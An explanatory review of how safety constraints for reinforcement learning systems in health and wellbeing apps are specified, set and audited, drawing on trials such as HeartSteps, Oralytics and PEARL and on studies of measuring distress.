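# Specifying and auditing safety constraints in reinforcement learning for health and wellbeing

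## How reinforcement learning systems act on a person's health over time

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes a series of decisions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its later decisions to increase the total. In health, such programs help to decide when a phone should suggest a walk, how much insulin a patient should have, and how a chatbot answers someone who is upset. The program usually interacts with the same person repeatedly, and the score it learns to increase is seldom a direct measure of health. A safety constraint is a separate requirement that some measure of harm stay within a stated limit, even if exceeding the limit would raise the score. Auditing a constraint means checking whether the system met it, using evidence that another person can re-examine.

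### The parts of a learning system, in one walking app

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to be active. *Personalized HeartSteps* (Liao, Greenewald and colleagues, 2019) describes a version built for a 90-day trial in people with stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. Five times a day, at times the user has picked, the app chooses between two *actions*: sending a suggestion or sending nothing. The *state* is the information the app has about the user at that moment: location, steps in the past half hour, yesterday's total, the temperature, and how many suggestions the user has had lately. If the sensors indicate that the user may be driving, sending nothing is the only option. The *reward* is the logarithm of the number of steps in the next 30 minutes. The *policy* is the rule that turns a state into an action or, in HeartSteps, into a probability of sending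 a suggestion.

Nobody knows in advance what will get a given person walking, so the program has to experiment. Sometimes it takes the action that looks best so far, and sometimes it tries the other one to learn more. Each night it revises its estimates, which slightly changes its policy for the next day.

The *horizon* is how far ahead the program counts rewards when it compares actions. Gazi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*, give the two usual forms. With a fixed horizon of H decisions, the value of a policy from a starting state s is the expected sum

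V(s) = E[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H | S₁ = s].

The alternative is to count all future rewards but multiply each one by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every decision that separates it from the present. This works roughly like a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) decisions. At γ = 0.95, the horizon is about 20 decisions, which is four days in HeartSteps. A program with a horizon of one decision is called a contextual bandit. It picks the action with the highest expected immediate reward in the current state and ignores what follows.

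HeartSteps learns during use, while other programs learn from stored records and try nothing on patients while they learn. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) divided past hospital stays from one database into 24-hour steps, learned a policy for steroid doses from them, and checked the policy on a second database. Most reinforcement learning in healthcare is of this kind, according to Zhao (2026) in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, because experimenting on patients would be unacceptable. But the records show only what clinicians chose to do, and not always why, and a policy may recommend a rarely used treatment for which there is little data. The two approaches can also be combined. An earlier HeartSteps study sent suggestions at random to 37 adults for 42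 days, and the later version took its starting estimates from their data.

### Three kinds of system

Just-in-time adaptive interventions (JITAIs) are apps that repeatedly decide whether and how to prompt a person, based on the person's current state. *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 13,463 Fitbit users that compared a learning program with random messages, messages that followed a fixed rule, and no messages. Each day the program chose one of six message themes and one of two delivery times. Its reward was the change in steps over the next 24 hours, relative to the person's earlier pattern. It chose at random 20 to 30% of the time to keep learning. Its users walked 296 more steps a day than people who got no messages after one month, and 210 more after two. Over the same period, its lead over random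 messages fell from 218 steps a day to 147. None of the trial's four primary comparisons, all made at two months, reached statistical significance.

An app like this makes almost all its decisions without human involvement, but it chooses from options that people wrote beforehand. The PEARL program ran at midnight and had chosen every user's message by 5 a.m. Its arm of the trial had about 3,400 people, so nobody could have reviewed each choice individually, but behavioural scientists had written or checked every message it could send.

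Treatment advisers choose doses, and digital therapeutics, which are software that delivers or steers a treatment, choose the amount and type of therapy a person gets. In hospital medicine, according to *Beyond Prediction* (Perera, Habib and colleagues, 2025), the state is typically a patient's vital signs and laboratory results, the action is a drug dose or ventilator setting, and the reward combines short-term severity scores with long-term outcomes such as survival. The insulin adviser in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* had a reward based on blood glucose. In a first trial with 16 patients, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol per litre and nobody had severely low glucose, but the trial had no comparison group and so cannot show how much of the fall the program caused. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile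 Health Tools*, a protocol for people with chronic back pain, bases its reward on daily pedometer counts, which determine the intensity and type of psychological support each patient receives.

Autonomy varies most in this group. Some of these programs only generate hypotheses for researchers, some advise a clinician, and some control a device. Zhao argues that the more immediate and irreversible the action, the more evidence should be required. The review *Corticosteroids in septic shock* says that a future system advising on steroids for the condition should not prescribe them autonomously.

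Chatbots trained on people's ratings also fit this scheme, though less obviously. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the whole reply, and the policy is the language model. During training, people rate replies or pick the better of two, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and its predictions serve as the reward. After release, the chatbot normally replies immediately, without a clinician reviewing the reply or a set of approved messages to choose from. Developers who use ratings don't have to define a good reply themselves, but Zhao says that learning rewards from preferences still involves a choice of values. A rating given right after a reply records the rater's immediate reaction, which may have little to do with how the user is doing a month later.

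### Why weeks of contact change the problem

A prompt affects how a person responds to later ones. In the first HeartSteps study, suggestions had less effect on walking the longer people took part. Suggestions sent after a period of frequent prompting were less effective at the time and were associated with lower rewards later. Liao and colleagues therefore had their program track "dosage", a running measure of recent prompting. At each decision time, the program multiplies the old dosage by 0.95 and adds 1 if the app has sent anything since the previous decision time. A suggestion loses half its weight after 13 or 14 decisions, a little under three days, and a user who received one every time would approach a dosage of 20. The program favours sending a suggestion only when the likely benefit exceeds a penalty for future fatigue, which depends on the dosage.

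The harm can also arrive later than the benefit. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes a program designed for a 36-week trial called ADAPT, in which the reward is a weekly questionnaire score for how people feel about being active. The paper includes a diagram of a prompt's expected effects, based on expert opinion that the trial has yet to test. A prompt may make activity more appealing and so raise the next weekly score. It may also make the app seem less useful, which affects the following week and lowers the score after that. If the diagram is right, anyone who judged a prompt by the next weekly score alone would miss the later harm.

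The data for one person rarely support giving a program a long horizon. Liao and colleagues warn that a program which looks only at the immediate reward may send too many suggestions, but they also note that looking further ahead makes learning slower and noisier. For Oralytics, a toothbrushing app with 140 decisions per user, Trella, Zhang and colleagues chose a contextual bandit, even though they accepted that yesterday's message probably affects how someone takes today's (*Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*, 2022). *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes* (2026) points out that there is also little guidance for setting γ in such apps. Some newer work, such as *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (2026), explicitly models how engagement changes over time. But according to Liu and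 colleagues, most deployed systems are still bandits that aim at fairly immediate outcomes. Slow harms are then largely outside what the program optimises, so only a constraint is likely to cover them.

People also tire of repeated prompts, and some stop using the system. Prompts can lose their effect, and *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) suggests this happens especially when they come at inconvenient moments or vary too little. Someone who deletes the app supplies no further data. In PEARL, 11.3% of participants withdrew. The rate was highest among those who received no messages, so prompting is unlikely to have been the main cause. The analysis also excluded anyone without at least seven days of 500 steps or more in each month, so the average left out users who stopped wearing the tracker. Zhao cautions that a missing response may be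 a sign of disengagement, and that treating it as neutral hides this.

Small harms can also accumulate. One badly timed message to an unhappy person matters little, and a reviewer who looked at messages one at a time would approve every one, but thirty in a row may do real harm. Prompting apps reach people for whom this matters. The trial in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* ran for 24 weeks in people with both diabetes and elevated symptoms of depression, and two of its three groups got daily messages.

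These effects matter more because the reward is usually a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what people really want, rather than health itself. The Oralytics team wanted to reward the quality of brushing, but the sensor data arrived reliably only if the toothbrush dock was plugged in and the user stood within a few feet of it. The team rewarded duration instead, capped at 180 seconds so that the program would not learn to encourage overbrushing. In the REINFORCE trial, which used reinforcement learning to personalize text messages for people with diabetes, electronic bottles recorded pill-taking. The trial's report, *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, leaves the effect on long-term clinical outcomes to future work. Engagement, measured by replies or minutes in an app, is a looser proxy than either because it can rise when someone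 is lonely or cannot sleep, as well as when the app helps them.

### A small invented example

The app in this example and all its numbers are invented. Once a day, the app decides whether to prompt its user. Its reward is engagement, measured in points. It separately records a cost, which is harm, measured in units.

| | Calm day | Distressed day |
|---|---|---|
| Share of days | 80% | 20% |
| Average number in 30 days | 24 | 6 |
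| Reward for a prompt | 1 point | 2 points |
| Cost of a prompt | 0 units | 1 unit |
| Reward and cost without a prompt | 0 | 0 |

The constraint limits the cost to d = 3 units in 30 days. An app that always prompts earns an average of 24 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 36 points and incurs a cost of 6 units, twice the limit. Prompts on distressed days earn twice as many points, as they might if unhappy people were more inclined to open the app, so a program trained only on engagement gains most from prompting on the days when prompts do harm. Because it has a cost and a limit as well as a reward, the problem is a simple constrained Markov decision process, the standard model for such decisions.

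To keep the arithmetic short enough to do by hand, the example assumes that distress comes and goes independently of the app, that prompts never lose their effect, and that nobody quits. These assumptions leave out most of what makes long contact difficult, but the example does keep one difficulty, which is that users differ. Six distressed days is an average, and one user may have two in a month while another has twelve. "Within 3 units in 30 days" does not yet specify whether the limit protects each user or only the average user.

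### Three ways to fail

If a user of this app comes to harm, the developers may have written the wrong constraint. For example, the app might learn of distress only from a daily question, which people skip when they feel worst. Prompts on those days then add nothing to the recorded total, which stays under 3, and no amount of training or testing against that constraint will reveal the problem. Zhao puts this stage, the formulation of the problem, at the bottom of a ladder of evidence, and asks developers to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

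Training can also fail to meet a sound constraint. The program might learn a policy for which the constrained quantity appears to be 3 units on the training data but is 4 on new data, or the records might contain too few distressed days to show whether the policy meets the constraint. Checking for this failure requires statistical evidence about whether the data can support the comparison, how uncertain the estimate is, and whether it holds under plausible changes in the assumptions.

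The last possibility is that the policy met the right constraint before release and broke it afterwards. A policy that accrues 3 units toward its safety limit among people who are distressed on 20% of days accrues 6 among people who are distressed on 40%. Such changes in population are common. Gazi and colleagues recount that HeartSteps went first to sedentary adults in the American Midwest, then to people with hypertension in the Northwest, and later to adults with obesity in the Southwest. The policy can also cause the shift itself, because changing what users receive can put them in states that the earlier data hardly covered. A developer who checked the limit before release therefore has to check it again on the people who use the app.

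## Deciding which harms to constrain and where to set the limits

A developer may worry that an app will pester people who are already unhappy. That worry is too vague to train a program on or to audit. To turn it into a constraint, the developer has to write down the harm, who bears it, which events count as instances of it, the period over which they are counted, the limit, the response to a breach, and who approved these terms.

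### Writing the constraint down

In the invented example, the harm is that a prompt makes a bad day worse, and it falls on users in distress. The event is a prompt delivered to the phone on a distressed day. The period is 30 days, and the limit is an average of d = 3 events per user. If the average goes above 3, the app stops prompting on distressed days until a clinician has reviewed the records. A clinician and a panel of patients approve these terms and sign a dated copy. If the developer leaves any of the seven entries blank, whoever writes the code will decide it, probably without noticing.

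The table does the same for five common worries about a larger invented app, which sends up to three prompts a day and includes a chatbot. The numbers illustrate the form and are not clinical advice.

| Worry | Who bears it | Event that counts | Limit and period | Response to a breach | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too many prompts | Every user | A prompt reaches the phone | 10 per user in any 7 days | Send no more until the count falls | Patient panel |
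| Prompting during distress | Users on distressed days | A prompt reaches the phone on a distressed day | 3 per user in 30 days, on average | Stop prompts on distressed days; a clinician reviews the records | Clinician and patient panel |
| No referral in a crisis | Users in immediate danger | A reply to a message about immediate danger omits the crisis contact | None, at any time | Show the contact, alert the clinician on call, switch to fixed replies | Clinician and ethics board |
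| Growing dependence | Regular users, especially isolated ones | A user's dependence score rises 5 points above its starting value | In 90 days, at most 2 users in 100 more than in a comparison group | Stop rewarding time in the app; offer those users human contact | Clinician and ethics board |
| Loss of trust | All users, including those who left | A user reports that the app misled or pressured them | 2 users in 100 per month | Withdraw the messages concerned and tell users why | Patient panel and ethics board |

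The event is usually the hardest entry to get right. The limit on prompts counts arrivals on the phone, because what a person receives can differ from what the program decided. *Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes two faults that a count of the program's decisions would have missed. In Oralytics, the learning program worked correctly, but another component sent blank schedules to some phones. In MiWaves, an app for young adults who use cannabis, an out-of-date list of participants led the system to give one person the action meant for another.

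The crisis constraint counts failures to refer, but an app that never detects a crisis never records such a failure, so someone has to read a sample of the conversations that the app did not flag. No single message makes a person dependent, so a list of forbidden messages would not help. The dependence constraint therefore limits an outcome, measured relative to a comparison group because some people's scores would rise even without the app. A survey of current users will understate loss of trust, because the people who have lost it are the most likely to have deleted the app.

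The response to a breach has to suit the harm. When Oralytics could not build a proper schedule, it fell back on sending each prompt with probability 0.5, which kept the trial's data usable and is harmless enough for toothbrushing. In the small invented example, the same fallback would prompt on half of the six distressed days and use up the entire limit of 3 units a month. Sending nothing is safer there, but it would be harmful in a crisis.

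### Exclusions, budgets and penalties

A developer can constrain a system with a *hard exclusion*, which rules out an action in certain states regardless of the reward, or a *budget*, which allows harm up to a limit. Alternatively, the developer can add a *term in the reward* that penalizes harm without limiting it. An exclusion suits harms that are severe or irreversible even if they happen only once, provided the system can detect the states in which the action is forbidden. For example, HeartSteps sends nothing to a person who may be driving. A budget suits harms that are individually small but add up, such as those from prompts sent on days when a person is distressed. For mild annoyance, a term in the reward may be enough.

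Whether a constraint acts as an exclusion or a budget depends on its limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a constraint soft when its limit is higher than the lowest cost any policy could achieve. In the small example, that lowest cost is 0, so a limit of d = 3 is soft. A limit of 0 would amount to an exclusion. Since costs cannot be negative, their average can be 0 only if no user ever incurs any.

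Zhao advises against relying only on a very large negative reward to enforce an exclusion, because optimisation can trade the penalty off against other rewards. Suppose a chatbot earns 2 points for a reply that keeps the conversation going and 0 for one that refers the user to a crisis line, but loses 100 points if it fails to refer someone in crisis. If it estimates a 1% chance of a crisis, carrying on gains 2 points and has an expected loss of 1, so it carries on. It refers the user only when the estimated chance is above 2%. A penalty of 1,000 points lowers that threshold to 0.2%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero.

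Delay makes this worse. If the harm is discovered 60 decisions later and the program discounts at γ = 0.95, the penalty of 100 shrinks to 100 × 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 points. The chatbot would then refer people only when it estimated the probability of a crisis to be at least 43%. Someone must still judge what should trigger an exclusion, but anyone can read the trigger, and it does not change when replies become more engaging.

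Penalties of ordinary size have a different weakness, which *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) discusses for deep learning in general. If the penalty in the small example is c per unit of cost, a prompt on a distressed day is worth 2 − c points to the program.

| Rule | Prompts on distressed days | Engagement in 30 days | Cost in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty c below 2 | All | 36 points | 6 units |
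| Penalty c above 2 | None | 24 points | 0 units |
| Limit d = 3 | Half | 30 points | 3 units |

At c = 2, every choice on distressed days earns the same, so nothing steers the program towards 3 units. Ramirez and colleagues give a case in which no fixed penalty makes the right answer even tie for best. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below a limit ε between 0 and 1. The right answer is the interior point where sin x = ε. With a fixed penalty, the program minimises cos x + c·sin x instead. That curve bends downwards, so its lowest point is always at one end of the range, either π/2, which breaks the limit, or 0, where cos x is higher than it needs to be.

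Even where a suitable penalty exists, finding it takes trial and error. In one example, the aim was to train a network with at least half its parameters set to zero. Searching for the right penalty took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can meet the target in one.

Their objection about accountability matters most for an audit. Lowering a penalty from 2.1 to 1.9 looks like routine tuning, yet in the small example it raises the cost from 0 to 6 units a month. Raising the limit from 3 to 6 is just as bad, but anyone who reads the specification can see the change. Ramirez and colleagues do not object to penalties for soft preferences and concede that constrained problems can be hard to solve.

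### Harm as a price: Oralytics and CARL

The Oralytics toothbrushing app shows a penalty in sensible use. Trella, Zhang and colleagues, in *Reward Design for an Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2023), wanted their bandit program to allow for the fatigue that frequent messages cause. They defined the reward as R = Q − C. Brushing quality, Q, is the number of seconds of brushing minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, capped at 180. The burden term, C, is zero if the app sends nothing. If it sends a message,

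C = ξ₁ · 1[B̄ > 111] · 1[Ā > 0.5] + ξ₂ · 1[Ā > 0.8].

Each 1[…] equals 1 when the condition inside holds and 0 otherwise. B̄ is the user's average brushing quality over the past week, and Ā is the share of recent decision times at which the app sent a message. Both give more weight to the latest days. Experts on the team chose the thresholds because they believed that people who already brush well are more easily annoyed. The team planned to set both weights, ξ₁ and ξ₂, to 100. With these weights, the penalty for messaging a user who brushes well is 100 points if the app has recently sent messages at 60% of decision times, and 200 points if it has sent them at 90%.

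To choose the weights, the team simulated trials with 72 users and 140 decisions each. They tried values from 0 to 180 for both weights, under three assumptions about how much responsiveness users lose when the app sends too many messages. A burden term of zero did worst in every setting. This result gives only limited support for the burden term, because the simulated users began to lose interest at exactly the thresholds written into C. The simulation could help choose the weights, but it could not show whether 50% and 80% were the right thresholds for the penalty. It also used data from 13 people who had received no messages, so the team had to assume how users would respond to messages.

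The team judged the weights by the brushing quality they produced, so burden counts only to the extent that it worsens brushing. By this measure, a message that irritates someone who brushes anyway does no harm. The reward also doesn't cap the number of messages, so a user above the 80% threshold could keep receiving them if the predicted gain in brushing exceeded the deduction. That seems acceptable for toothbrushing reminders. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analysed 72 of the 79 participants in the later trial. The program learned that morning messages were not worth sending to engaged users who brushed almost ideally and had recently received messages 45% of the time. Because the reward included a deduction for burden, this result may partly reflect the deduction the team chose rather than how users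 responded.

A method can carry the word "constraint" in its name and still work by penalties. Chatterjee and Avazov (2026), in *A digital twin-based comparative reinforcement learning framework for personalized behavioral recommendation*, call their procedure constraint-aware reinforcement learning, or CARL. It runs on digital twins, which here are simulated people whose sleep, diet, stress and other habits change from day to day. Each day the program recommends one of eight healthy behaviours and receives

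effective reward = health reward − Σⱼ λⱼ · 1[constraint j violated].

The designer fixes the weights λⱼ, and the program maximises the total over a year. The formulation includes no limits. Most of the "constraints" are targets for the user's own habits, such as 7 to 9 hours of sleep, 30 minutes of activity and at most 2 hours of screen time. The program is penalised when the user sleeps badly, but not when it recommends things too often or at a bad moment.

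Chatterjee and Avazov list the frequency of violations among their measures, but their results tables give rewards and computing times. They compared learning methods on populations of 25 to 200 simulated users, and the average effective rewards were all between about −16.4 and −15.1, so penalties outweighed health rewards. These totals don't show which targets the simulated users missed, or how often. *CARL* (2026), a different method with the same name, trains language models to plan. It too adds a weighted "constraint-aware" term to the reward.

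### The Responsible Reinforcement Learning framework

Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose a design for behavioural health apps that has both a price and a limit. The state has three parts, s = [u, h, e]. Here u stands for slowly changing facts such as a diagnosis, h for the history of engagement, and e for an estimate of the user's emotional state from text, tone of voice or self-report. With e in the state, the policy can treat the same person differently on a calm day and a distressed one, provided the estimate is right. The reward also has three parts:

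R = w_eng · r_eng + w_emo · r_emo − w_safety · 1[safety violation].

These stand for engagement, the fit between the action and the user's emotional state, and a penalty for violations. Separately, a cost C records ethical or emotional violations, and training looks for the policy that maximises

E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ Cₜ] ≤ d.

A Lagrange multiplier λ sets the penalty per unit of cost. It rises when the estimated cost exceeds the limit d and falls when the cost is below it. To avoid picking the three weights by hand, the paper suggests either comparing policies along the trade-off between engagement, emotional fit and safety, or letting the program learn the weights.

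Keeping the cost separate from the reward is an advantage over CARL because it gives an auditor a stated limit to check. The rest of the design is weaker. Keerthana and Gupta report no experiment, although their conclusion refers to "our experiments". They outline a simulation in which actions that do not fit the user's emotional state reduce engagement and raise the cost. Its only rule for mood is that mood tends to rise when the program engages sensitively and to fall when it disengages or ignores the user. This rule omits the effect of an unwelcome prompt on mood. It also treats holding back as harmful, whereas in the small invented example, doing nothing is the best action on many distressed days.

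The design also penalizes violations twice, once in the reward and once through the constraint. Suppose that, in the small example, both penalties count prompts on distressed days. With w_safety = 1, a prompt on such a day is worth 1 point instead of 2, and λ settles at 1 instead of 2, so the policy is the same as without the extra penalty. With w_safety = 3, the program never prompts on distressed days, so the limit of 3 has no effect. The extra penalty therefore either is redundant or overrides the limit that people approved. Having both makes sense if they cover different events, but the paper does not define the events precisely enough to tell.

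They call d "predefined" and say that it depends on the domain, but offer no way to choose it. The limit could apply to tactless recommendations, user distress or clinically unsafe actions. Combining these into a single total would require someone to decide how many tactless messages equal one dangerous one. Discounting can also make a limit looser than intended. The app that always prompts accumulates a cost of 6 units in 30 days by a plain count, but only about 3.1 when discounted at γ = 0.95 per day. A clinician who set d = 3 with a plain count in mind would therefore permit almost everything. The printed update rule also lets λ fall below zero when costs are under the limit, which would reward the program for doing harm. The usual version, which Ramirez and colleagues give, prevents λ from falling below zero.

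The proposed measures of success have faults of their own. The "engagement rate" is the share of decisions at which the *system* chooses to engage. An app that prompted every day would score 100% even if its user had thrown the phone in a drawer. "Emotional alignment" is the share of decisions at which

sign(e) · sign(f(a)) > 0,

where e is the user's mood and f(a) is some emotional score for the action, which the paper does not define. If f measures how positive an action sounds, a soothing reply to a distressed user multiplies a minus by a plus and counts as misaligned, whereas a gloomy reply counts as aligned. A designer could escape this by giving a minus to every action suited to low mood, but then the result depends entirely on how the designer labelled the actions. A program trained on such a score could learn to match misery with misery.

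### Who should set a limit, and whether small changes matter

Experts on the Oralytics research team picked the thresholds and a university ethics board approved the study protocol, which is a fairly typical arrangement. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* describes the discount factor as "ultimately a clinical decision", and its model lets care providers set the penalty for a patient's disengagement. Clinicians are well placed to say which events are dangerous and how soon harm would show, but patients are better judges of what is tiresome or humiliating to receive on a phone.

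Patients can also set limits individually. In *Using LLMs to improve RL policies in personalized health adaptive interventions* (Karine and Marlin, 2025), users state preferences and constraints in their own words, and a language model filters the policy's actions accordingly. The evidence comes from simulated users. An obvious rule for a real app would let users tighten any limit but not loosen those on crisis referral or dependence, since a person who is becoming dependent may well ask for more contact. Developers have to say what is technically possible, but they should not make the final decision on limits if they gain from engagement.

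An ethics board can approve a limit only if the protocol states it in terms the board's members understand. A patient can dispute a limit of "three prompts on distressed days per month", but nobody can interpret a weight of 100 without knowing the scale of the rest of the reward. It also helps to show the board how much engagement is possible under each limit. In the small example, a limit of d = 0 allows 24 points of engagement, and each further unit of harm adds 2, up to 36 points at d = 6. Because engagement is only a proxy, the board has good reason to ask what the 6 points gained by moving from d = 0 to d = 3 do for anyone's health before it accepts any added harm.

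The team has to make these decisions early because, as Trella and colleagues note, changing the algorithm midway through a preregistered trial would jeopardise the study's validity. It should therefore find out beforehand how much the results depend on each choice. It can change the limit, the period, the definition of the event and the reward weights slightly, one at a time, retrain the program after each change, and compare what the resulting policies do as well as how they score. Zhao wants this to be a primary analysis, because if small changes in the reward produce a qualitatively different policy, the study has found a fault in the specification rather than a best policy.

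The small example passes one such test and fails another. Tightening the limit d from 3 to 2 reduces prompting gradually, from half of distressed days to a third. The result is more sensitive to the definition of distress. If a stricter cut-off on the daily question halves the share of days that count as distressed, from 20% to 10%, an average user has three such days a month. With d still at 3, the app can then prompt every day without exceeding the limit, so the constraint no longer restricts prompting.

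Results from real data can be just as sensitive to definitions. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) used a registry of 129,000 stroke patients to test whether learned policies for anti-clotting drugs would improve on actual practice. Apparent improvements appeared mainly in analyses whose reward still reflected how ill patients were initially, and they shrank when the researchers removed the part of the outcome that prognosis could predict. For Oralytics, the best burden weights depended on the assumed loss of responsiveness and on whether the team considered the average user or the quarter who brushed worst. The team chose intermediate values as a compromise. Approvers who see the range of results behind such a compromise can judge whether it protects the users they are most worried about.

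## Measuring distress, wellbeing and trust

A limit on prompts during distress protects people only if the app can identify the days when they are distressed. Nobody can observe distress directly, so the app has to infer it from what people report, what their phones and watches record, how they write or speak, or what a clinician concludes. Keerthana and Gupta's design relies on such an estimate, but they give no data on its accuracy. Many of the accuracy figures in recent validation studies are too low for a constraint to rely on.

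### Five sources of a cost signal

| Source | What it measures | How often | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief self-reports | Feelings at the moment | Up to several times a day | People skip questions or answer carelessly |
| Validated questionnaires | Symptoms or wellbeing, typically over two weeks | Every few weeks | Cannot show which day was bad |
| Phone and wearable data | Heart rate, movement, sleep, noise | Almost continuously | Only weakly related to feelings, especially in new users |
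| Classifiers of text or voice | Signs of distress in words or sound | Whenever the person writes or speaks | Miss unusual wording; may not work in a new group |
| Clinician ratings | Professional judgement of a person's risk or of a reply | On samples and flagged cases | Clinicians disagree, and their time is expensive |

Self-reports are the most direct source. Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, asked 782 students in Spain how they felt four times a day for two weeks. The students answered 77% of the prompts on average. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the answers had a reliability above 0.97 for telling students apart, but only fair to moderate reliability (above 0.43) for tracking changes in the same student, which is what a constraint on distressed days needs. Several studies have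 also used a German set of mood questions adapted for healthy people before anyone had validated it, according to *Psychometric Evaluation of Ecological Momentary Assessment Items for Mood*.

The accuracy of questionnaires is better known. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (Wiley, Schwoebel and colleagues, 2026) cites meta-analyses that compared the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale, with diagnostic interviews. Treating a score of 10 or more as positive correctly identified 85% of people with depression (*sensitivity*) and 85% of people without it (*specificity*). The Edinburgh scale, designed for use around childbirth, was about as accurate. Even with this accuracy, about four in ten positive results would be false if 20% of an app's users were depressed. A score covering two weeks also cannot show whether a particular prompt came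 at a bad time, so questionnaires are better suited to measuring harms that develop slowly, such as dependence.

Phones and watches can collect data without any effort from the user, but they are much less accurate. In *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data*, Akre-Bhide, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained models on 195 people with depression and tested them on 50 others. They report the AUROC, which here is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen sad moment a higher score than a randomly chosen moment without sadness. Guessing would give 0.5. The models scored 0.573 for sadness, and their score of 0.508 for happiness was no better than chance. The figure for sadness rose to 0.710 when the researchers kept only the answers "not at all" and "extremely". Models usually do better once they have data from the same person. In an earlier study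 they cite, accuracy at predicting mood fell from 78.7% to 59.4% without such data. Sensor estimates are therefore likely to be worst for new users.

The measured accuracy of a voice classifier depends partly on what researchers compare it with. Wiley and colleagues tested an open-source model, trained on about 35,000 people, that estimates depression from speech. It scored about 0.71 on recordings from general psychiatric interviews. On recordings from pregnant women, it scored 0.510 against a version of the PHQ and 0.645 against a modified Edinburgh scale, although the same women had answered both. The model tracked crying and sadness but not the physical symptoms in the PHQ, such as tiredness, which pregnancy itself can cause. The researchers had not planned to compare the questionnaires in advance, but a developer who used only one would have reached a different conclusion depending on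 which they chose.

The most serious events are rare, which is a problem for text classifiers. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study led by the maker of the mental-health chatbot Ash, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues used a language model to look for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians read a random 600 of these without seeing the model's results and found such signs in six. The model had flagged all six, along with five of the other 594, so its specificity was 99.2% but only 6 of its 11 flags were correct. With so few cases, its true sensitivity could be as low as 54%. A separate classifier built into Ash missed one user's private code, in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and its urgency.

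In the same study, two clinicians agreed on 332 of 343 conversations about whether there was any risk. Clinicians agree far less about whether a chatbot's reply was good. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 replies. Their agreement ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is the usual minimum, and was lowest for replies about suicide and self-harm. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), the most common disagreement was between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". Raw percentages make agreement look higher than these scales do, but the difference is still large. A cost function that counts users at risk is therefore better grounded than one that scores the quality of replies. Automated graders of replies have the same weakness if developers check them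 against such ratings.

### When the detector is wrong

Suppose the small invented app has a detector that flags 70% of distressed days and 10% of calm ones. In an average month, it flags 4.2 of the 6 distressed days and misses 1.8. It also flags 2.4 of the 24 calm days, so 4.2 of its 6.6 flags, or 64%, are correct.

The app prompts on every unflagged day and on 3 flagged days a month, chosen at random. It logs one unit of cost for each prompt on a flagged day, so the logged cost is exactly 3 and the constraint appears to hold. The true cost is

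1.8 + 3 × (4.2 / 6.6) ≈ 1.8 + 1.9 = 3.7 units.

The two kinds of error partly cancel, and how much depends on how often the user is distressed. Some flagged days were actually calm, so the log overstates the harm on those days by about 1.1 units, but it omits the 1.8 units from missed days.

| Distressed days in 30 | Logged cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 3 | 6.1 |

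The log is the same for all three users, but it understates the harm most for the user who is distressed most often. Developers who know the detector's error rates can correct for them. For the average user, allowing about 1.9 prompts on flagged days instead of 3 brings the true number of prompts on distressed days down to 3. But if the detector caught less than half of distressed days, prompts on the missed days alone would exceed the limit, and the app would also have to withhold prompts on some unflagged days.

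Catching 70% of distressed days is optimistic for phone and watch data. If the detector's scores on calm and distressed days follow bell curves of equal width, its performance corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90. Akre-Bhide and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.573 for sadness. At that level, a detector that wrongly flagged 10% of calm days would catch only about 15% of distressed ones. The same policy would still log 3 units, but the true cost would be about 5.9, almost as much as if the app prompted every day.

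### Passing mood and lasting wellbeing

Even a perfect detector of distressed days would measure only how people feel that day, and some useful treatments temporarily make people feel worse. *Early‐stage randomised controlled trial of therapist‐supported online cognitive therapy* tested a treatment for young people with post-traumatic stress. Six of the seven adverse reactions were temporary increases in symptoms after exercises on traumatic memories. After 16 weeks, 11 of the 16 treated participants had reliably improved on one questionnaire, compared with 1 of 13 on the waiting list, and nobody in either group had reliably got worse. A program penalised for each day of distress would have learned to avoid the memory exercises.

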